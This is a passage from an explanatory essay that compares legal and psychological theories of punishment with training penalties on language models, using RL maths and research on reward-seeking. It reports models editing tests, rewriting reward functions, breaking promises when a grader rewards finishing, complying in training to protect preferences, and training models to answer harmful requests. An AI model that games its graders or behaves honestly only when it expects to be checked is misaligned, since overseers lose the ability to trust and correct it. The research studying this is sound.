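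Lepper's finding also fits a different explanation. OpenTextBC's *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* presents the toy experiment as a case of self-perception, in which people work out their attitudes from how they behave. A child who notices that he left the toy alone for almost no reason may infer, without feeling any discomfort, that he doesn't like it. After resisting temptation, he may also infer that he is honest.

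These experiments were small and old, and a large replication has since failed to find a related effect that dissonance theory predicts. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 5,000 participants across 39 laboratories. Some students wrote essays against their own views, and the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those who had no choice. The two groups did not differ, although students who wrote these essays did move towards the position they had argued for, compared with students who wrote about something neutral. The study didn't involve threats, so it doesn't refute Freedman's findings, but it is a reason to be less confident that dissonance explains them.

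Even if the effect is real, it requires the mild threat to work. All the children obeyed, and only a child who leaves the toy alone has to explain his restraint to himself. A €50 fine might keep a half-convinced protester at home, where she may decide that blockades were never much use, but a convinced protester will go anyway. Aronson and Carlsmith mention an earlier experiment in which people who made a great effort to reach an unattractive goal persuaded themselves that it was attractive. By the same reasoning, a protester who has paid a fine for a blockade has a motive to think that the blockade was worth it. A penalty slightly too small to stop her could then be the worst one for changing her mind. Nobody has shown this for real protesters, and preferring one toy to another is very different from holding a moral conviction.

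Proast had also preferred mild penalties, but he expected dissenters to change their minds by hearing new arguments. The children heard no new arguments, and if they came to like the toy less, it was because they had to make sense of their own behaviour. This could have happened just as easily with an excellent toy, so a government could use the effect against a good cause as well as a bad one.

### Does punishment erase a response or only suppress it?

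Researchers can control an animal's history far more closely than a child's. In the 1930s, the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. Rats in this situation gradually stop pressing, which psychologists call extinction. Skinner made the lever slap some of the rats' paws during the first ten minutes of extinction. These rats pressed less than the others while the slaps lasted but more afterwards, and by the end of the second day the two groups had pressed about the same number of times in total.

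In *An Experimental Study of Punishment* (1944), William Estes gave rats electric shocks for pressing a lever. The shocked rats pressed less, but if the punishment had been mild and brief, they recovered and went on to make about as many unrewarded presses as rats that had received no shocks. Estes concluded that punishment suppresses a response without weakening it, because a response weakens only when the animal makes it and gets no reward, and a punished animal stops making it.

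If something similar is true of people, a fine could preserve the belief behind an act. Suppose blockades don't influence governments. A protester who takes part in twenty of them may notice this and give up. If a fine keeps her home after the second one, she can go on believing for years that blockades would have worked.

Estes also found that shocks reduced pressing even when they came at random, whatever the rat was doing. He therefore thought much of the effect came from fear of the whole situation, since a frightened rat does less of everything.

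Nathan Azrin and William Holz reached a more favourable view of punishment in their chapter *Punishment* (1966), which drew largely on experiments with pigeons that pecked a key for grain. They found that its effect depends greatly on how the experimenter punishes. Mild shocks reduced pecking at first, but it often recovered while the shocks continued. When the shocks stopped, the birds sometimes pecked faster for a while than they had before the shocks began. Intense shocks immediately after every peck could stop the pecking altogether, and it might not return until long after the shocks ended.

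In these experiments, unlike Estes's, the pigeons could usually still earn grain by pecking, so a bird that resumed pecking when the shocks ended behaved as Becker would expect of someone whose fine has been repealed. Estes's rats went back to pressing a lever that no longer produced food, so their recovery is better evidence that the old learning had survived the punishment.

Azrin and Holz also reported that punishing every response suppressed it more than punishing only some, but that the animals recovered faster afterwards, possibly because they could easily tell that the punishment had stopped. A bird shocked for every peck needs only one free peck to notice the change, while a bird shocked for one peck in twenty might take far longer. Punishing every offence may therefore deter best while it continues, but lose its effect soonest after it ends.

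If an animal never resumes a response after severe punishment has ended, that is weak evidence that the punishment erased the response instead of only suppressing it, as mild punishment might. An animal that never responds again can't discover that the shocks have stopped, so it would behave the same way if it remembered perfectly well how to get food but was still afraid to try.

A better test is to change the surroundings. In *Renewal after the punishment of free operant behavior* (2015), Mark Bouton and Scott Schepers taught rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then punished pressing with shocks in another until the rats had largely stopped. The rats started pressing again when they were put back in the first chamber, and also when they were put in a third, where they had been neither trained nor punished. They had learned not to press in the chamber where they were shocked,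 but still had the original habit.

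## Is a training penalty a deterrent, or does it alter the agent?

A rat feels the shock that follows a lever press, but a language model in training doesn't normally see its score. The training program uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, and the adjusted model produces the next response. Unlike the threat of a fine, a low score can therefore make an act rarer even if the model has no information about the penalty.

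### How one low score changes a model

The simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, changes the model after a response by the rule

θ ← θ + α(*r* − *b*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*).

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the response, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that response to that input. θ stands for the model's parameters, and the arrow means the program replaces their old values with new ones. As before, *r* is the reward and *b* is the baseline (in Becker's model, *b* was the offender's gain). The step size, α, is a small positive number that the developers choose. The gradient, ∇log π(*y* | *x*), contains one number for each parameter: the rate at which the logarithm of the response's probability would rise if that parameter increased.

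Take the refusal that scored 0.3 when the average was 0.6. For simplicity, suppose the model has only four parameters, one for each possible response. A response's probability is *e* raised to its parameter, divided by the sum of the same term for all four responses. The parameters all start at zero, so each response starts with a probability of 25%.

1. The model draws the refusal and the grader gives it 0.3, so *r* − *b* is −0.3.
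2. In this small model, the gradient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the refusal's own parameter and −0.25 for each of the other three.
3. With a step size of one, the refusal's parameter changes by −0.3 × 0.75 = −0.225, and each of the others by −0.3 × −0.25 = +0.075.
4. The new parameters give the refusal a probability of about 19.8% and each of the other responses about 26.7%.

The vague answer gains as much as the full one, even though it would have scored below the baseline. Penalising one response doesn't show which alternative is better, so the alternatives have to be scored too. Adding up the changes for all four responses gives the result in the earlier example, where the refusal fell to 18% and the full answer rose to 33%.

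The training rule works on a model with four parameters, which can't expect, understand or mind a penalty. It works the same way on a model with billions of parameters, even one that can explain fines well. The larger model's expectations matter only if they affect which response it gives.

Some punishments that Bentham considered useless, such as those under a retroactive or secret law, would therefore work in training. A developer can invent a scoring rule after the model has responded, never tell the model about it, and still make the response less likely.

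### Selection and anticipation

Suppose that, after many low scores for refusing, a model hardly ever refuses harmful requests worded as maths problems. The scores may have selected against refusing, so that the model now answers without representing a grader. The model is deterred only if it answers because it recognises that the request looks like a training task and predicts that a grader would give a refusal a low score.

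On the training tasks, the two models behave identically. If they became convinced that nobody was grading, the first would keep answering, while the second would lose its reason to answer and might go back to refusing. *Optimisation* (2026) draws the same distinction for any entity that is good at achieving some outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide the entity's behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome, and often both are true.

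Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is an early statement of the distinction in AI. Turner argued that being rewarded in training doesn't necessarily make an agent pursue reward for its own sake, though many researchers expected this of sufficiently capable agents. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because rewards change the agent during training.

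Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the rubbish away, and these are probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no obvious motive to seize it, because nobody has ever rewarded it for thinking about the button. Supposing the bin is in a blue room, Turner asks why we should expect the robot to learn "putting rubbish away leads to reward" any more than "putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue". He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

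In a 2023 note, Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods like the one above. In some other methods, the agent estimates the future reward from each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate, so expected reward guides its choices by design. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

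Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which is a more serious problem for the robot example. Turner (2025) withdrew one of his arguments for this reason in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had assumed that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was. But if a model already produces thoughts about reward, training can strengthen them.

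The update rule shows how. A response is a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the logarithm of its probability is the sum over those tokens:

log π(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this simple method multiplies the gradient for every token of the reasoning and the answer by the same *r* − *b*. If reasoning about the grader leads to better scores, the program makes that reasoning more likely along with the answer.

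Suppose a model produces 20 responses to a task. One begins by working out what the grader wants and scores 0.8. The other 19 score 0.6 each. The average is 0.61, so the first response is 0.19 above average and the others are 0.01 below. If the model has one parameter for each way of beginning and the step size is one, the chance that it begins by reasoning about the grader rises from 5% to about 7% in a single round. This invented example shows how selection could produce a model that anticipates what the grader wants. If reasoning about the grader had scored no higher than the other responses, the chance would have stayed at 5%.

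Whether this happens in practice may depend on the training tasks. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad set of tasks might favour thinking about reward, because this can help with tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, whereas a habit of tidying is useful only when there is something to tidy. *Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model, in which more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even when the model rarely reasons about reward at the start. Another toy model, in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, suggests that what a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first. Neither toy model is evidence of how often real models learn to anticipate their graders.

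By 2025, AI models often obtained reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Some people took this to refute Turner. He replied that these models had found unintended ways to satisfy a test, which doesn't show that they valued the reward signal itself. He cited an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually into rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

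Readers of the 2025 essay disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that models like OpenAI's o3 do optimise for reward in a weak sense, because they try unusual things that training never directly rewarded in order to have "solved the task". Another doubted that the difference between this and wanting the signal itself would affect anyone's plans, except where a model could overwrite the number. The weak sense is enough for deterrence, because a model that avoids a response when it expects a low score is deterred even if it would never tamper with the scoring, just as a burglar who stays at home because he expects prison is deterred whether or not he would bribe the judge.

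### A fine or a treatment?

In a 1959 lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed five features of a standard case of punishment. It involves pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant. It is imposed on an actual or supposed offender for an offence against legal rules. People other than the offender administer it intentionally, and their authority comes from the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

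No legal system imposes a training penalty, but Hart counted punishments in schools and families as secondary cases of punishment. A developer has at least as much authority over a model as a teacher has over a pupil, and sets up the scoring deliberately, even if software assigns the scores. So in terms of authority and intention, a training penalty is about as close to punishment as a school detention is.

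A training penalty differs from punishment even more in that it doesn't require an offence. A response can score below the baseline without breaking any rule, as the vague answer did when it scored 0.5. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the scoring penalised refusing a harmful request even though refusing followed one of the rules in the model's document.

The requirement that punishment be unpleasant is the hardest for a training update to meet. Nobody has shown that updates are unpleasant for a model, and they don't have to be unpleasant to work. An update could frustrate a preference the model might have learned about its own future behaviour, but this wouldn't show that the model feels anything. If an update is neither unpleasant for the model nor contrary to its preferences, most of what Hart meant by punishment is missing.

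Like a training penalty, a fine lacks the condemnation of a full punishment, but it leaves the protester as ready to sit in the road as she was before. If she is rich enough, she can pay it every week. A model can't keep refusing and accept the low scores, because each low score makes it less likely to refuse. In Becker's terms, the model has no opportunity to decide that the act is worth the penalty.

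Suppose that, instead of fining the protester, a court secretly gave her a drug after each blockade that made her slightly less likely to join another. She wouldn't have to know about the drug or dislike it. This is much closer than a fine to what a training penalty does through selection. Most people would call the drug a treatment, though not one they would want a court to use. Hampton and Duff would both object to it, because their theories require the state to leave the offender free to reject its message.

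However, a doctor normally has some idea of what is causing the trouble, whereas a training update changes whichever parameters lower the probability of a response fastest. These needn't be the ones behind a preference. In a model that represents its grader, they might be the ones that encode what the grader penalises. The low scores would then alter the agent, as a treatment does, but by teaching it which acts are penalised.

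### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model anticipates its grader by using cases where the grader rewards one thing and the model's users or developers want another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built such cases for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what earns reward. A belief here is information that affects what the model does, and a grader can be the software that scores a model in training, a monitor or an evaluator.

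The obvious way to test for reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of text showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model returned 4. But other models recognise the setup as a test and do what the user asked because they expect the testers to approve, so a good result may itself come from reward-seeking.

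The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs before the test. They trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented claims about what a grader rewards as established fact. The documents never showed an AI model acting on this information, because the models being trained might have copied the behaviour.

The researchers began with choices of coding style that have no right answer. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. To separate these explanations, they trained one copy of a model on a story in which the grader prefers comprehensions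 and users prefer loops, and another copy on a story with those preferences swapped.

The *grader gap* is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

grader gap = *R*(*G*\_f, *D*\_¬f) − *R*(*G*\_¬f, *D*\_f).

*R* is the share of responses that have a feature *f*, such as comprehensions. *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party, which could be users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law. The subscripts show what each prefers, with ¬f meaning the alternative to *f*. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its responses and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Any original tendency to use comprehensions cancels out because both copies started with it. A negative gap means the model follows the opposing party's preference over the grader's.

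A strong effect can produce only a small gap in percentage points when a feature is already very common or very rare. The researchers therefore converted each share to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting in many comparisons. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about 0.70, which is larger than the 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three broader sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the version's gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original model. That explanation is reasonable,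 but it means that the change in a model's gap is better evidence than whether the gap is above zero.

### The gap grows during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pair of parties, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

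The average gap rose from the early checkpoint to the late one whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the choice was among users, the leadership and European law. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing what they read, since that should have made them more responsive to the other parties too. The researchers examined several other explanations, including later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the rise.

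The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but weaker and less consistent on two of the other sets. It also comes from one training run of one model family. These checkpoints were unreleased and the finished o3 model had further training, so the result doesn't show how strongly the finished model sought reward.

Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks scored only by whether the code passed its tests, and both learned to edit the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86 after this training. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already reported that gpt-oss-120b seemed to become reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. The invented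 documents were all about OpenAI's graders, so they might also have influenced a Chinese model less.

The documents did not mention editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change its coding style to suit the grader. The larger gaps therefore suggest that the training taught the models something broader about satisfying whoever scores them.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

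Coding style is morally neutral, so the researchers also tested promises. A model has to write a program but needs a restricted editing tool to finish it. To get the necessary rights, the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can keep its promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish.

One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in its roughly 300 attempts.

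| Checkpoint of the o3 run | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy in the 87% cell. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference when the grader wanted the task finished, but the checkpoint nearly stopped breaking its promise when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. In one example the researchers selected, the model recalled the leadership's view of lying, reasoned that the grader would run tests that an unfinished program would fail, and then made the promise and broke it.

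This looks a lot like deterrence. The act and the model's training before the documents were the same in both cases, but the model could expect a different response to score well. A reward for honesty also works as a penalty for dishonesty. If this reading is right, the late checkpoint was far easier to deter than the early one.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its starting rate, whichever party they described as valuing honesty. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more prominent. A similar effect could have occurred at the late checkpoint, but it can't explain why the two late copies differed so much. In a second test, where a model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, the difference was again small early in training and large later.

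A belief about the grader could cut promise-breaking to 9%, but this kind of honesty depends on the model expecting someone to reward it. The late checkpoint behaves like the haulier, who dumps whenever he thinks a fine is unlikely. A model might likewise decide that a penalty is unlikely on a long task that it believes nobody will check.

The experiments don't show why a model would follow its grader. It could value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the definition of reward-seeking covers both. For example, a model might comply during training to protect a preference that further training would otherwise change.

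### Changed beliefs, unchanged preferences

If developers give a model low scores whenever it breaks a promise, the model could become less inclined to break promises anywhere. Or it could learn that graders penalise broken promises in tasks like the ones in training, and stay just as willing to break them elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may have the second effect on a reward-seeking model, changing its beliefs about what is rewarded but not its underlying preferences.

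The update rule does not distinguish between a version of a model that keeps its promise because it prefers honesty and one that keeps it because it expects a grader to reward honesty, if both give the same response. They receive the same score, so the gap between reward and baseline is also the same, and training does not favour the honest version. Their scores can differ only on tasks where they respond differently, and such tasks will be rare in training if the second version predicts its grader well.

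The warning is still mostly a hypothesis. As preliminary support, the researchers cite earlier work by some of the same team, in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own experiments deliberately altered a model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. The results show that beliefs about a grader can control a model's honesty, but not that an ordinary training penalty changes only those beliefs.

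Freedman's schoolboys are a fair comparison. Most of them went back to the toy robot once the severe threat was gone, and Freedman could discover this just by removing the threat. With a model, developers must also make sure that it doesn't treat the absence of a grader as another test, and current models often interpret situations as possible tests.

For that reason, Højmark and colleagues want developers to look for reward-seeking during training by testing checkpoints, as they did with o3. A sudden rise in the grader gap might mean that the scoring has begun to reward something the model represents as unwanted. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the method would detect this in a training run where nobody already knew of a problem, and copies of more capable models might notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

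## How large must a training penalty be to overcome a learned preference?

Suppose earlier training has left a model with a strong preference for some act, and its developers now penalise the act. Whether the preference survives depends on the size of the penalty, how often it applies, and how far the new training lets the model change. Developers often control this last factor directly. They measure how far the model has moved from its starting policy, the one it had before the new training, multiply the result by a number, β, and subtract it from the reward.

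The KL penalty has a practical purpose. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy for reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. A blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, even though one mention earned the full reward.

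### The best policy when change has a cost

Let *x* be the input, *a* a response, π₀ the starting policy and π the new one. Training with the cost tries to maximise

Σₐ π(*a*|*x*) *r*(*a*,*x*) − β Σₐ π(*a*|*x*) ln[π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the model gives more responses it rarely gave before. *Learning When to Think* (2026) shows how to calculate the best policy in four steps.

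1. The probabilities must sum to one, so making one response more likely means making others less likely.
2. At the best policy, no such shift can improve the total. An extra sliver of probability must therefore be worth the same on every response.
3. On response *a*, it is worth *r*(*a*,*x*) − β(ln[π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)] + 1). Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging gives ln π(*a*|*x*) = ln π₀(*a*|*x*) + *r*(*a*,*x*)/β + another constant.
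4. Raising *e* to the power of each side gives

π\*(*a*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*a*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*a*,*x*)/β).

The best policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, with the results rescaled to sum to one. The rewards shift the starting policy without replacing it, and they shift it more when β is small. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists had derived it by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

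Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The starting policy is the prior belief and the exponential term is the evidence, so a penalty works like evidence against the act. A model that starts with a 90% chance of taking the act is like a person who is 90% sure of something. The arithmetic is the same, but a low score needn't be evidence that the act is bad, because a faulty grader's scores change the policy just as much as a sound grader's.

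### A preference as a head start

Suppose the model must choose between the act and one alternative. An act with a probability of 90% then has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 50% the log-odds are zero, and below that they are negative.

Let the two responses score equally except that the act gets a penalty of size *F* with probability *p*. Its average reward is then lower by *pF*. Dividing the formula for the act by the formula for the alternative gives

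log-odds after = log-odds before − *pF*/β.

The learned preference gives the act initial log-odds of 2.2, which the expected penalty must offset. With β = 0.1 and *F* = 1, a penalty that falls unpredictably on half the cases lowers the log-odds by 5, to −2.8, and the probability of the act from 90% to about 6%. If the penalty falls on a tenth of the cases, the log-odds drop by only 1 and the probability falls to about 77%. The break-even expected penalty, which makes the act and the alternative equally likely, is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22.

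The best policy still includes the act 6% of the time, even though the alternative always scores at least as well, because there is also a loss for changing the policy. With half the cases penalised, a policy that stayed at 90% would lose 0.45 on average in penalties. One that gave up the act completely would avoid the penalties but lose 0.230 for the change. The best policy loses about 0.029 in penalties and 0.196 for the change, a total of just over 0.224.

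GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) state the same break-even condition in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and test it in a small simulation. The policy started out fairly likely to give a response that scored 0.75 and less likely to give one that scored 1.0. Under the condition, the policy should favour the higher-scoring response once β fell below about 0.13, and the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

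The table gives the expected penalty needed to bring an act down to a chosen level when β is 0.1.

| Starting probability | Down to 50% | Down to 10% | Down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 99% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.15 |

Making the alternative ten times rarer at the start adds only about 0.23 to the necessary penalty. Overturning a preference that looks almost absolute therefore doesn't take a much larger penalty than overturning a fairly strong one, provided that training reaches the best policy.

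A β of 0.1 may also overstate the penalty needed to overcome the preference. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value. At that value, the break-even point for the 90% preference drops to 0.0022, so a penalty of 1 on one case in 455 would be enough. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work drops the β term altogether, in which case any expected penalty above zero makes the alternative the better choice.

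A large β preserves the model's old tendencies whether or not they are good. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested β values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On one set of tasks, the model trained with the highest value had about a 21% chance of producing a correct answer in eight tries, compared with 82% for a model trained by a different method.

Readers of the blog version disagreed about whether staying close to the starting policy is valuable in itself. One called it more of a hack and thought developers should put what they care about into the reward. Another thought it an important safeguard if people can't give good feedback on complex tasks. The second view is stronger when the penalty itself is a mistake. For example, if scoring penalises refusals to help with serious harm, developers should want to keep the starting policy's tendency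 to refuse.

### When the model can tell which cases are penalised

Now suppose the model can tell from the input, such as the wording of the request, whether the act will be penalised. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the objective splits into a separate problem for each input, so the best policy on one input doesn't depend on the rewards for another. In the penalised half of cases, the log-odds of the act fall by 10 and its probability drops to about 0.04%. In the other half, its probability stays at 90%. Overall, the act happens in about 45% of cases, compared with 6% when the model couldn't tell which cases would be penalised.

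| Share of cases penalised | Act overall, if unpredictable | Act overall, if recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 81% |
| 50% | 6% | 45% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9% |

A bigger penalty doesn't help when the agent can recognise which cases are penalised. If the penalty *F* rises from 1 to 100, the agent still chooses the act 90% of the time in unpenalised cases. A bigger penalty helps a lot when the agent can't predict which cases are penalised, since a penalty of 5 on a tenth of cases has the same effect as a penalty of 1 on half of them.

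An imperfect cue still preserves most of the behaviour that a perfect one would. Suppose half the inputs contain a phrase that raises the chance of a penalty to 0.9, and the chance is 0.1 on the rest. The average chance is still one half, but the rate of the act falls to 0.1% where the phrase appears and only to 77% where it doesn't. The overall rate is about 38%.

A haulier who knows which forest roads have cameras can likewise keep dumping waste on the others. The model needn't expect penalties as he does, but if it represents its grader, its belief that nobody is grading could serve as the cue for the penalised act.

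Real models use the same parameters for all their inputs, so they don't keep those inputs as separate as the formula assumes. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the scoring rewarded harmful answers only in maths wording, but these answers also spread somewhat to requests rewritten as computer code.

In a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a similar problem with models that learned to misbehave and then received corrective training. They seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the misbehaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. This training wasn't all reinforcement learning, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't test the formula.

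### How far Becker's condition carries over

Becker's risk-neutral offender is deterred when *pf* is larger than his gain, *b*. The model comes to favour the alternative when *pF* is larger than β times the penalised act's head start. In both cases a stronger attachment needs a larger expected penalty, and doubling the chance of an unpredictable penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. If the act also earns some reward, as cheating on a coding test can, the expected penalty has to offset that too. For an act that earns an extra 0.3 in reward and starts at 90%, the break-even expected penalty is 0.52, with 0.3 offsetting the reward and 0.22 offsetting the head start.

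The state has to take the offender's *b* as given, but developers can shrink the corresponding quantity by choosing a smaller β. It is as if a court could halve how much the climate protester cares about the climate before setting her fine.

The head start also measures how often the model does something, which is different from how much it values doing it. A model that opens 99.9% of its letters with "Dear" has a head start of 6.9 for that word, three times that of the preference in the example. This doesn't show that the model values the greeting, but a penalty would still have to overcome the habit.

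Becker's offender stops once the penalty reaches a threshold, whereas the model's probability of acting falls gradually as the penalty grows. Just past the break-even point, the act still happens almost half the time, so a developer who wants a dangerous act to be very rare needs a penalty far larger than 0.22. No finite penalty reduces the probability to zero, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential can't give zero.

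Under the formula, a large enough expected penalty can outweigh any learned preference, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, which makes the preference's head start finite. Sacred values differ because they have no finite *b*. If a language model refused all trades as people with sacred values do, the refusal would appear in the formula only as a very high starting probability.

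The effect of removing the penalty on the act depends on whether training continues. If developers stop training, the rate of the act stays at 6%. But if they remove that penalty and keep training with the penalty for moving away from the original policy, the original policy is the best one, so the rate climbs back towards 90%.

### Training that stops short

The formula describes the end point of training, which real training may never reach. Stopping early can have much the same effect as a KL penalty on changing the policy. In the simplest version of the update, the program multiplies each probability by *e* to the power of its gap, so every round lowers the log-odds of the act by *pF*. Ten rounds without a KL penalty therefore produce the same policy as training to the end with a β of 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the general point that stopping once the policy has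 moved a certain distance implicitly applies a KL penalty.

Other methods take much longer to overturn a strong preference. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) analyse the ordinary policy-gradient method, which changes a response's parameter at a rate proportional to its probability. A better response that the model rarely tries therefore becomes more likely only slowly. Suppose there are two responses, a penalty of 1 in every case, no separate penalty for change, and a step size of one. A penalised response that starts at 90% probability then takes about 7 rounds to fall to 50%. One that starts at 99% takes about 54, and one that starts at 99.9% takes about 506. The penalty needed to outweigh these preferences grew slowly, but the training time grows roughly tenfold from each starting point to the next.

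A penalty may also move the policy to the wrong alternative. Mei and Osband simulated a policy with three responses that scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It initially chose the worst 94% of the time, the second best 5% and the best 1%. At first the second-best response gained more than four times as fast as the best one, mainly because the policy produced it more often. The policy drifted towards the second-best response and took over 7,000 rounds to escape it. If the second-best response is a variant of the penalised act that the grader misses, the penalty may mostly produce more of that variant.

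With GRPO, the size of the penalty may hardly matter. GRPO divides the gap between each reward and the group average by the spread of the rewards, so if the penalty is the only difference in reward, a penalty of 100 produces the same update as a penalty of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong scoring, the success rate under GRPO settles at a level that depends on β and on the starting rate. The model's initial preference therefore still affects the result, and a larger penalty does nothing to overcome it. If other parts of the reward also vary, the size of the penalty relative to them still matters.

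GRPO may depart from the formula in another way. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that in practice it may estimate a different measure of distance from the starting policy than its designers intended. The best policy under that measure has a different form, and the act in the first example would fall to about 18% instead of 6%.

A program can penalise only the responses that the model produces during training. If the model performs an act once in a million responses and the program samples 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that the program ever scores that act. Even a penalty of 1,000 would probably never apply. The same is true of an act that the model performs often, but only in situations that the training tasks leave out.

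## What happened when training was set against a model's learned preferences?

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests worded as maths problems. They did the same with copies of the model that had first learned a rule against helping with serious harm. They call this *opposing RL*, meaning reinforcement learning that rewards a model for going against rules or preferences it learned earlier.

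The copies had learned five rules through three stages of character training: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The researchers first trained each copy on invented documents that described the rules in various settings. They then showed the original model the rules, kept the answers that followed them, and trained each copy to give such answers without seeing the rules. Finally, a judge model rewarded each copy's answers when they followed the rules.

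In the RL that opposed the model's learned preferences, another judge gave each answer a reward between 0 and 1 for how usable it was and how completely it covered the request. For harmful requests in ordinary wording, the program made this reward negative, so a full answer earned −1. A refusal earned close to zero in either wording, so it fell below the baseline only where other responses scored higher.

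The table shows how many maths-worded requests the models answered harmfully. The test requests were ones they had not met in training.

| | gpt-oss-20b | Character-trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Before opposing RL | 8% | 0.3% (copy given rules without reasons) |
| After 60 steps | 82% | 60% |
| After 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |

Character training delayed the change but didn't prevent it. By step 120, the copies had passed the level the original model reached at step 60.

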